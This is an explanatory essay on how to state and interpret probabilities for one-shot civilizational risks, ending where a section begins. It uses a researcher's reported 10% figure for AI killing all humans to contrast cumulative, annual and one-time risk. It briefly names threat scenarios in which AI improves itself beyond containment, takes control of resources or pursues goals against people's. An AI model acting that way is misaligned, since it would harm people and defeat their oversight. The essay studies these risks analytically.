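# Choosing reference classes when communicating one-shot civilizational risks

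## What a risk figure refers to, and how to convert one kind into another

The reference class of a probability is the set of cases that the probability describes or comes from. When a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the reference class is days with weather like today's, and rain follows about 30 in every 100 of them. A single-event probability is one given for a particular event without a reference class. Civilizational risks are dangers that could ruin or end human society as a whole, such as a large asteroid impact, a nuclear war, a very severe pandemic or a loss of control over artificial intelligence. Public statements about these risks often give single-event probabilities. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" might refer to one event, one year, one lifetime, or a transition that humanity goes through only once. Those are very different amounts of danger, but listeners often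 compare them as if they were the same.

In September 2026, one such figure reached a very large audience. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that attention to AI risk surged after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI systems act in line with human goals, replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company do believe AI could kill everyone. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes the sentence that made the headlines: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

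### What a listener has to know

Hubinger's post is clearer than most statements of its kind, but to understand its figure, a reader still has to know what outcome it refers to, who would be affected, over what period and under what conditions, and what the estimate is based on.

Hubinger's 10% is the chance that every human being dies, but some other well-known figures cover a wider range of outcomes. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) put his number next to a 10–20% chance of extinction from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a 25% chance from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that things go "really, really badly". A future can go really badly with billions of people still alive, so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% may be consistent. One person's estimates can also differ widely depending on the outcome chosen. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*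 collected historical comparisons for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), where AGI means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The average chance of human extinction by 2070 was between about 0.03% and 4%, depending on the kind of average, while the average share of humanity's present resources that such a system would control was 16% to 26%.

Hubinger's "all humans" makes clear who would be affected, but many risk statements don't. "A 10% chance that this drug harms patients" could mean that one patient in ten falls ill, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of a bad batch that makes every patient ill.

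Reporters had the most trouble with the period. Hubinger's decade runs to September 2036. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which most readers would take to mean about 2030, and he gave no probability. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, although the summary under the headline gives Hubinger's figure correctly. The headline applies Hubinger's ten-year risk to a period of about four years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted both men and a third researcher, Samuel Marks, who wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" in "the next few years". Its opening line summarized all three as warning that AI could destroy humans this decade.

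Omitting the time period also makes risk figures hard to compare. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, recalled a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave 10% to a catastrophe from losing control of advanced AI, and called this close to Hubinger's figure. Nolan gave no time period for the survey's 10%, and the survey's outcome included disasters about as severe as extinction. A reader therefore cannot tell from the matching numbers whether Hubinger and the typical researcher held the same belief.

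Conditions are easier to overlook. According to Maxwell, Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and worries about later systems that could improve themselves. Maxwell also writes in the opening sentence that the 10% applies "without proper safeguards", a phrase that does not appear in the post. If that condition belongs there, the overall risk is smaller than 10%, because proper safeguards may arrive in time. For example, if there were a 50% chance of that, and no risk once they were in place, a conditional 10% would become an overall 5%. If the condition does not belong there, the 10% already accounts for the chance that safeguards work, and a reader who lowers the figure for that reason counts that chance twice.

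That leaves the grounds. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, a post on a software engineer's own blog, argues that most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume an expert estimate in the strong sense. Epidemiologists who gave figures during the COVID pandemic had populations to study, earlier outbreaks to compare and well-tested biological mechanisms. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Such numbers, in Gold's words, are "subjective credences built mostly from priors and judgment", that is, degrees of belief that start from what a person already thought likely. As a description of Hubinger's figure this is fair, and "I personally think" concedes as much. Gold also concludes that the number "has no evidence behind it", which is a stronger claim and does not follow.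 A researcher's judgment can draw on years of watching how models behave without any formula that leads from those observations to 10%. (Whether an event without precedent can have a reference class at all is a separate dispute.)

In Maxwell's and Chen's headlines, "more than 10%" also became a flat 10%. "More than 10%" is a lower bound, so a person who privately believes 11% and a person who privately believes 50% could both write it.

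### Kinds of risk figure

Much of the confusion arises because in ordinary speech people state a few different quantities as just a percentage or a number of years.

| Term | What the figure gives | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-event risk | The chance of harm each time something happens | The chance of a crash on one flight |
| Annual risk | The chance of harm within one year | The chance that burglars break into a given house this year |
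| Cumulative risk | The chance of harm at least once over a stated period longer than a year | The chance of at least one flood in the house during a 30-year mortgage |
| One-time risk | The chance that a passage people make only once ends in catastrophe, after which that risk is over | The chance of dying while a surgeon removes one's appendix |
| Return period | The average time between events of a given size | A "100-year flood" |
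| Individual risk | The chance that a given person dies or comes to harm | The chance that a particular commuter dies on the road |
| Societal risk | The chance that an event harms many people at once, together with the number harmed | The chance that a dam bursts and drowns more than 500 people in the valley below |

The first five terms concern time and occasions, and the last two concern people, so a complete figure needs a term from each group. A motorist's chance of dying on the road this year is an annual individual risk. Hubinger's figure, as worded, is a cumulative societal risk with the largest possible number of people harmed. It may also be a one-time risk, if the danger comes from a single transition to AI far more capable than people.

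Per-event figures are the hardest to use alone, because the listener also needs to know how often the event happens. In Freitas-Groff's averages for familiar extinction threats, such as asteroids and supernovae, a threat that occurs has about a 0.12% chance of wiping out humanity. The average chance over fifty years is about 0.005%, some twenty times lower, because most of these threats seldom occur. The speaker must also decide what counts as one event. For AI, it could be an accident, the release of a model or the invention of the whole technology. Freitas-Groff admits that trouble defining an event sometimes puts the per-event and long-run estimates out of their expected order.

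### Four parts of a correct reading

A listener has read a risk figure correctly when four things are true:

1. The listener can say what the figure covers: the outcome, the people, the period and the conditions.
2. The listener can judge its size, which includes telling whether it is larger or smaller than a figure for some other period.
3. The listener knows what it rests on, whether a long record, a model or one person's judgment.
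4. The listener does not take it as a verdict on what is acceptable.

A reader can misunderstand one part and still understand the others. Someone who read only Chen's headline would get the deadline and speaker wrong, and so misunderstand the coverage, but could still have a sound idea of how large 10% is. The non-technical people Gold describes, who hear "10%" and assume it is an expert estimate, may understand the coverage but be mistaken about the grounds.

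People easily move from "how likely" to "too likely", but a probability alone doesn't determine whether a risk is acceptable. Axios, in its piece on the extinction debate, observed that inside an AI laboratory a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison suggests that a 10% risk from AI is intolerable. That may well be right, but it also depends on what the technology offers, who bears the danger, whether they agreed to it and what the alternatives are. Listeners can read the figure correctly and still disagree about whether the risk is worth running, provided they base that judgment on these considerations and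 not on the number alone.

The list omits worry, which is separate from understanding. A person may understand Hubinger's figure perfectly without worrying about it, or worry after badly misreading it. Gold's post partly conflates the two. Gold endorses another engineer's complaint that spreading such fear is irresponsible, which concerns worry, and argues that the figure passes for an expert measurement, which concerns understanding. Evidence for one complaint is not evidence for the other, and a way of stating risk that raises alarm may not improve understanding.

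### Converting between one year and many

Judging the size of a figure often means carrying it from one period to another. Write p for the chance of harm in one year. The chance of getting through that year unharmed is 1 − p. The chance of getting through two such years is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n years it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. What is left over is the chance of harm at least once:

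cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1% a year, the chance of thirty safe years is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%, so the cumulative risk over thirty years is about 26%. Over a hundred years it is about 63%. A cumulative risk C over n years converts back to a yearly risk p with the formula p = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). A 10% risk over ten years is about 1.05% a year.

Multiplying the annual risk by the number of years gives nearly the same answer when the total is small. For ten years at 1.05%, multiplication gives 10.5%, while the true figure is 10%. The error grows with the total, and for a hundred years at 1%, multiplication gives 100%, which wrongly implies that catastrophe is certain. n can also count events instead of years. A diver with a one in a thousand risk of an accident on each dive has about an 18% chance of at least one accident in 200 dives.

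Flood engineers have long used this conversion. *The '100-year flood' fallacy* (Oleson, 2014) reports a complaint by Richard Vogel, a hydrologist at Tufts University, that return periods give people a false sense of security. The 100-year flood is the one that the river exceeds once a century on average, which means a 1% chance in any year and, by Vogel's figure, a 64% chance of a larger flood within the next hundred years (the exact value is 63.4%). Under the formula's assumptions, there is about a 37% chance of no such flood in a hundred years, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, although the phrase suggests that one comes every century.

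Vogel would rather have engineers talk about reliability, the chance that the bad event does not happen in a stated period. Earthquake engineers already do something similar when they relate the strength of new buildings to a level of shaking with a 2% chance of being exceeded in fifty years. That is equivalent to 98% reliability over fifty years, a return period of 2,475 years, or a chance of about 0.04% a year. These figures all describe the same hazard, but only the fifty-year figures cover a period comparable to a building's life.

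The formula relies on two assumptions that often fail. One is that the risk is the same every year. Vogel and colleagues studied decades of records from thousands of American stream gauges and found that floods in many areas had grown two- to threefold per decade, most of all around large cities, where paving sends rain straight into the rivers. Vogel therefore wants every flood map to carry a date. When the yearly risk changes, the total risk is one minus the product of each year's chance of safety, 1 − p, using that year's p. A danger of 0.5% a year for fifteen years and 1.5% a year for the next fifteen gives 26% in total, almost the same as a steady 1%. But someone who measured only the first fifteen years and projected that rate forward would predict 14% for the full thirty.

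Compounding an annual risk also requires the years to be independent, meaning that a safe year doesn't change the chances for the next one. This assumption fails whenever nobody is sure how dangerous the hazard is. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a hazard is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 2% risk every year. The risk in the first year is then 1%. The risk over a century is 43%, whereas compounding 1% a year would give 63%. The difference arises because the same uncertainty applies to all hundred years: if the hazard is harmless, it is harmless in every one of them. Each safe year is a little evidence that it is harmless, so the estimate for the following year should fall. Estimates of new dangers nearly always contain this kind of uncertainty, and compounding the first year's figure as if it were a known rate overstates the long-run risk.

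### Why a one-time risk does not convert

The formula fails more completely when the danger comes from a single transition. Suppose a transition to AI far more capable than people has an 80% chance of happening this decade and, whenever it happens, a 12.5% chance of ending in catastrophe. These numbers are invented; Hubinger's post contains no such breakdown. The decade's risk is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10%. A constant hazard of about 1.05% a year gives the same risk over the decade, so a speaker who says only "10% within a decade" has not told the audience which of the two they mean, even though the risks after that decade are entirely different.

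| Period from now | Constant yearly risk | One-time risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 10% |
| 30 years | 27% | 10% to 12.5% |
| 50 years | 41% | 10% to 12.5% |
| 100 years | 65% | 10% to 12.5% |

The one-time total cannot exceed 12.5%, because that is the chance of a bad ending even if the transition is certain to happen. Its value between 10% and 12.5% depends on whether and when the transition happens in the 20% of cases where it hasn't happened in the first decade. Under the constant hazard, people who survive the first decade face another 10% risk in the second, and the same in every decade after that. Under the one-time risk, survivors have most likely already gone through the transition. There is a 22% chance that it is still ahead of them, so their remaining risk is at most 2.8%.

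Freitas-Groff's document contains examples of both patterns. It separates risks that build up year by year from risks that attach to a single event, and reports each over ten years, over fifty years and per event. For familiar extinction threats, such as asteroids, the fifty-year average is five times the ten-year average, as expected for a small constant hazard. For serious defects in consumer products, such as recalled cars and withdrawn drugs, the average is 2.29% over ten years, fifty years and the product's whole life. A product either has the flaw or does not, so a longer wait does not add to the chance. Anyone who compounded the ten-year figure for defects would get about 11% for fifty years, nearly five times the reported figure.

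Converting a one-time risk into an annual one misleads in the other direction. In the invented example, 1.05% a year is a correct average for the decade, but nearly all the danger may fall in the one or two years when the transition takes place. A government that planned for a steady 1.05% would spread its precautions evenly over the decade instead of concentrating them in those years.

The distinction also matters when comparing precautions, because two policies can lower the decade's risk equally but leave different total risks. Suppose safety research halves the chance that the transition ends badly, from 12.5% to 6.25%. The decade's risk falls to 5%, and the total risk can't exceed 6.25%. Suppose instead that governments slow development until the transition has only a 40% chance of happening this decade, and that nobody uses the extra time to make it safer. The decade's risk again falls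 to 5%, but the total risk can still reach 12.5%. Freitas-Groff makes the related point that what ultimately matters is whether AI causes a preventable catastrophe, whatever the date.

AI risk may be a mix of both kinds. Axios listed several paths to "doom". In one, people use AI to design biological weapons or attack infrastructure, a danger that would return every year for as long as the tools were available and the defenses weak. In another, AI begins to improve itself faster than anyone can contain, which is closer to a transition that humanity goes through once. An estimate such as Hubinger's could combine the two, in which case no one can project it beyond the decade it covers without knowing how much of the risk comes from each.

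### A risk to everyone, stated per person

Per-person figures hide whether a risk would kill people separately or all together. If there is a 10% chance that everyone dies within ten years, then each person has a 10% chance of dying from that cause within ten years, or about 1.05% a year. That sounds like a risk a doctor might describe to a patient. Many older people already face a yearly risk of death of about that size from ordinary causes, and they still make plans.

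In a world of eight billion people, a disease might give each person an independent 10% chance of dying over a decade, while a single event might have a 10% chance of killing everybody in that time. The individual risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, 800 million, which is the average over all possible outcomes. But the disease would almost certainly kill very close to 800 million people and leave about 7.2 billion alive, whereas the single event would kill either nobody or everybody. An individual risk figure doesn't show this difference, but a societal figure does, because it gives the chance together with the number of people harmed.

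A figure for risk per living person leaves out how many people are harmed at once, and therefore whether anyone survives to help. Even after a terrible flood, neighbors dig people out, insurers pay claims from the premiums of those who stayed dry, and the town rebuilds or moves uphill. All of that depends on some people escaping the harm. Extinction leaves no one to help or rebuild. It also prevents later generations from being born, and risk per living person doesn't count them.

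No one could revise an estimate of human extinction risk after an extinction. Vogel's flood maps can improve because rivers flood repeatedly and gauges record each flood. People can die and lose property when an estimate of the 100-year flood is wrong, but engineers can then correct it. A return period is the average time between one event and the next, so it can't describe a "thousand-year extinction", because there would be no second extinction to measure to. People can learn about extinction risk only from near misses, smaller disasters and years in which nothing went wrong, and all their records come from a world in which humanity survived.

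## Whether an unprecedented catastrophe has a reference class

Human extinction has never happened, so anyone who estimates its chance has to use evidence from other events, and the estimate depends on which events they choose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is much older than AI and affects ordinary risks too.

The English logician John Venn described the reference class problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every event has countless properties, so it belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis, so his chance of benefiting from a move to Madeira is at most 10% based on the first statistic and 90% based on the second.

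In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases, proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Smith, that would be English people with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira, if anyone has counted them. The rule suits insurers, who have enough accidents on file to divide drivers by age, city and type of car. But narrower classes have fewer cases, and there are often no reliable statistics for a class that reflects every factor that seems relevant. For an event without precedent, the narrowest class contains only the event itself, so it has no statistics.

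Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that treating "10%" as the strength of the speaker's belief, rather than as a frequency, doesn't solve the reference class problem. The most permissive version of this view requires only that a person's degrees of belief fit together, so that the chances of extinction and survival add up to 100%. It needs no reference class, but it allows 0.001%, 10% and 99% on the same evidence, which gives nobody else a reason to plan around the number. A stricter version requires beliefs to match known frequencies, and then someone has to say which frequencies. Hájek finds that in the other main theories of probability, too, the versions that avoid the problem can't explain why a probability should guide anyone's decisions.

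Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional. Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and there is no further fact about his "real" chance. This removes the puzzle of which number is true, but Hájek concedes that Smith's doctor still has to decide which one to act on. A listener who hears "10%" faces the same decision, and can't begin to make it until the speaker says what the figure is conditional on.

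### Candidate classes for AI

Freitas-Groff tried six reference classes for superhuman AI. One, governments and corporations, treats organizations as agents more capable than any individual. It gives the share of resources under their control, 20% on average, rather than a probability of extinction. The other five give average chances of extinction, or of a serious defect in the case of products, over periods that start when superhuman AI arrives.

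| Class | What Freitas-Groff counts | First 10 years | First 50 years | Per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | Other species that died out | 1.6% | 6.7% | 8.9% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | Inventions that ended humanity (none so far) | 3.6% | 3.9% | No figure |
| Consumer products | Serious defects | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Critical incidents, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.014% | 0.07% | 0.0001% |
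| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological attacks and others | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% |

The highest fifty-year figure is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The classes also differ in how risk accumulates over time. The risk from AI incidents builds up year by year, as it does for asteroids, while the figure for inventions barely grows after the first decade. A new species arrives once, but its effects take time, and humans took thousands of years to wipe out so many large animals. If AI's effects came at that pace, almost none of the damage would occur in the first ten years. Freitas-Groff also tried measuring time by the amount of computation performed, which puts about a quarter of the effect of humans on large animals within ten years and all of it within fifty. The averages in the table mix these two assumptions about time.

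Venn's problem also arises within a single row, because the estimate depends on which species count as intelligent. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans reached them. If humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species, the figure is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too and, as far as Freitas-Groff knows, have not driven anything to extinction. Averaging over eight species of great ape gives 6%, and averaging over 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

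The row for inventions has a different weakness. No invention has ended humanity, so the figure depends entirely on the number of safe inventions and an assumption about the risk before counting them. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, the estimated risk after n safe cases is 0.5 / (n + 1). Eighty-one safe inventions give 0.6%, while grouping the same history into seven broad kinds of invention gives about 6%. These are close to the two ends of Freitas-Groff's range. Seven safe cases also don't rule out much, since humanity would still have had a 1 in 128 chance of surviving all seven if each had carried a 50% risk.

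Combining the rows also requires choosing how to weight and average them. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats. For the fifty-year figures, an ordinary weighted average gives the 4% in the previous section, while a geometric mean, which very small values pull down much further, gives the 0.03%. Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number, so that the more someone relies on what humans did to other animals, the more worried about AI they should be. The catalogue is therefore more useful for finding where people disagree than for settling on a figure.

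None of the classes accounts for the chance that anyone builds superhuman AI. But Freitas-Groff's summary presents the fifty-year result as a risk "by 2070", which is right only if the technology arrives almost immediately. Hubinger's decade, by contrast, started in September 2026, whether or not such a system exists yet.

### The record of natural extinctions

The years that humans have already survived are a much better reference class for natural dangers. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses them to put an upper bound on the total risk from nature, including dangers that nobody has identified. If the yearly risk is a constant μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been roughly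 one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so that figure is a less certain but still reasonable upper bound. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and the same one-in-ten standard gives it an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

One objection is survivorship bias. Only a species that survived can date its own fossils, so a long record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that if the risk had been high, most species that survived long enough to develop science would have developed it quickly, and would look back on a short history. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years and science typically took a million, the few species that reached science would typically have done so after only about 1,000 years. In the simplest model, where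 science depends on one chance development, correcting for the bias raises the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The argument fails if science always needs nearly 200,000 years, but the researchers find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe.

These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and the same calculation on those 81 years, at the one-in-ten standard, rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 2.8%. Hubinger's figure averages about 1.05% a year, some 9,000 times the tightest natural limit. The difference isn't evidence against the figure, because the historical record includes no years in which superhuman AI existed.

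Modern conditions may have changed even old dangers. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that the limit on natural extinction risk ignores how natural threats interact with the weak points of modern civilization. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues partly agree, since air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, but they still find some use for the limit. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must also believe that modern conditions have made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or at least 870 times using the tightest limit.

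### The case against using the numbers

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in 2024 in their newsletter, now named AI as Normal Technology. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

The inductive method estimates a risk from past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no reference class is uniquely correct, even for car insurance, but there the choice of data might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Freitas-Groff's table shows that the problem is much worse for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. This goes a little too far.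 Many people argue that AI is dangerous by pointing to what humans did to other species, and if that comparison is good enough to justify concern, it is fair to ask how often such encounters ended in extinction. The comparison is weak evidence, though, and policymakers have no agreed way to judge how weak.

The deductive way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a reliable model. Scientists estimate asteroid risk partly this way. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to rare large ones, and use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when machines will match the human brain by estimating how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider its assumptions far shakier, and point out that the calculation doesn't address loss of control.

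That leaves subjective probability, the forecaster's own judgment. In one 2022 tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times the lower estimates from professional forecasters. Critics considered the participants' written reasons mostly speculation that anyone might offer. A forecaster may have good intuitions that are hard to explain, but then the listener has to trust the forecaster's track record, which raises other problems.

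They don't object to these forecasts as research or as a help to private companies. But they hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that an unexplained number can't justify doing so. This objection would apply even to an accurate forecast if nobody could explain it to the people whose freedom is restricted. In May 2026 they similarly argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that restrictions based on anticipated harm need stronger justification.

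*AI as Normal Technology*, their longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. When astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, it was already either on course or not, and more measurements settled the matter. A 10% chance of nuclear war mostly reflects unpredictability about the future that further study won't remove. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, a "speculative" risk because its true probability may be zero and research might show this. This risk resembles the hazard in the previous section that had a 50% chance of being harmless. But a probability can be useful even when the true risk may be zero, just as the 2% chance of impact gave astronomers a good reason to keep measuring.

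### What the numbers are still good for

Molly Hickman, then a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make them in words that listeners interpret very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also do this when they recommend policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible" and say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk. Neither claim comes with a figure, but each depends on a view about probabilities.

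Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, made a related point in the comments. He argued that if the forecasts are too unreliable to support restrictions, they are also too unreliable to support confidence that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit freedom, but that gives no reason to think the risk is small.

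Narayanan and Kapoor rely on a reference class themselves. Calling AI a "normal technology" puts it in a class with electricity and the internet, and much of their policy advice draws on how societies adapted to earlier inventions. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, objects to inferring that "AI is like past technologies" from the claim that "impacts arrive gradually". Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they take only qualitative lessons from the past, not percentages. But a poorly chosen class can mislead people even if they don't use it to calculate anything.

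Hickman's best example shows how stating probabilities reveals a disagreement about something people could observe long before any catastrophe. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person raises their estimate to one in a thousand, and the second only to 10.2%, because the first had given such an attack a 1% chance and the second had given it 80%.

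The example also contains an inconsistency. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in a thousand chance that it leads to catastrophe already give a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk the first person claims to believe in. Nobody could have caught this if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

Numbers are also easier to track over time. Hickman recalls that in the winter before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some commentators wrote that it would not happen and President Biden called it a "distinct possibility". The Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, and the invasion began on February 24. Readers could see opinion shifting and soon learn who had been right. With forecasts of AI extinction, they can still see opinion shifting but mostly can't learn who was right.

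People can also interpret the same probability differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would have used that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. Still, because Khan gave a number, readers can see how much their standards for optimism differed.

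Some researchers look for an alternative to giving either a single percentage or no number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but suggests other ways to express them. The brief gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, and it could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden sides have stars. The brief's method, called Belief and Plausibility, reports these lower and upper figures. For AI extinction, the gap between them would be very wide. The width would reflect how limited the evidence is, but a government would still have to decide how to act on a range that may run from almost zero to a high probability.

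*Dark Speculation* (2025) addresses harms that analysts have not imagined, since people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. It proposes writing and refining detailed catastrophe scenarios, then having people with insurance underwriting skills estimate how likely and how damaging each would be. This could widen the list of dangers and make the reasoning easier to inspect, but the likelihood estimates for the most novel scenarios would still rest on judgment.

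### A forecaster's own record as the class

Another candidate is the forecaster's own past forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. A long record of good calibration would place even a one-off estimate in a reference class of past forecasts made with the same confidence. Listeners could then rely on the number without following the reasoning, much as they rely on a weather forecast.

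Judging forecasters by their track records raises the reference class problem again, because someone has to decide which past forecasts count. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting alien landings. A forecaster can also be well calibrated overall while being too pessimistic about technology and too optimistic about politics.

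They add a thought experiment about rare events. Two forecasters answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know every true probability, but one never goes below 1%, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. The better forecaster would need about a hundred million questions to reliably do better on the logarithmic score, a standard measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and about a trillion on the Brier score, which uses squared errors. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

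The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion is too strong. Overall scores hide the error because only one question in a hundred reveals it, and random variation on the other ninety-nine obscures it. An examiner who suspected the error would check only the forecasts of 1%. If the events really had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen in 300 independent questions, whereas if the chance were 1%, none would happen only about 5% of the time. For forecasts of 10%, 29 questions without an event would be enough. Very low estimates are much harder to confirm, since checking a claim of one in a million by the same standard takes about three million questions.

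The main difficulty is finding even 29 suitable questions, which would have to be independent of each other, resemble an AI catastrophe and already have answers. Most questions that are answered quickly are about the next month or year, when the world will look much as it does now, so a forecaster can do well by expecting little to change. That habit may not help in judging a technology that changes the world over decades. Someone forecasting the year 2100 also can't learn from frequent mistakes, as short-run forecasters do.

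Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait for outcomes by rewarding forecasters for predicting each other's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it did as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. But it depends on careful thought leading forecasters toward the truth. Where evidence is scarce, they may score better by guessing near the last published average, which would bring their answers closer together even if no one had learned anything.

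A track record can still support part of an estimate. In the previous section's invented example, the 10% risk this decade came from multiplying an 80% chance that the transition to far more capable AI happens by a 12.5% chance that it then goes wrong. Someone who has repeatedly and correctly predicted when AI would reach particular milestones deserves some trust on the 80%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are worth making, but warn that a milestone clear enough to score may be too narrow to matter. They agreed with Metaculus's 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Even a very good record on milestones doesn't support the 12.5%, because nobody has yet seen a transition of this kind end well or badly.

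## Experiments on single-event probabilities and number formats

When people hear a percentage without a stated reference class, they often supply one without noticing. Psychologists have studied this mostly with weather forecasts and medical risks.

### What people think "a 30% chance of rain" means

In fall 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities to imagine a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Each person picked the best and the worst of three explanations: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third. New York was the only city where a majority picked it as the best (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005).

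| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose the days explanation, a quarter chose time and a few chose region. In the four European cities, only a fifth to a third chose days. People in all four most often called it the worst explanation, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

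The mistake is serious because both wrong answers imply that rain is certain and that only where or how long it will fall is unknown. When people explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said it meant that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. By analogy, a listener could take "a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe" to mean that a catastrophe is coming and will strike a tenth of humanity, or that a tenth of researchers expect one. The words "all humans" in Hubinger's post rule out the first reading but not the second.

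People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives chose the correct interpretation, days, only slightly more often (the correlation was 0.2). Official explanations sometimes added to the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website described the percentage as the meteorologist's certainty, but then printed a table in which 30–70% meant rain "in some places".

The misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked how high the chance of rain would have to be before people took an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average was 56% for people who chose the "days" interpretation, 54% for "time" and 51% for "region". Confusion about what a probability refers to may matter more when the decision is less familiar, but the umbrella question gives no evidence of that.

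### Whether naming the class helps

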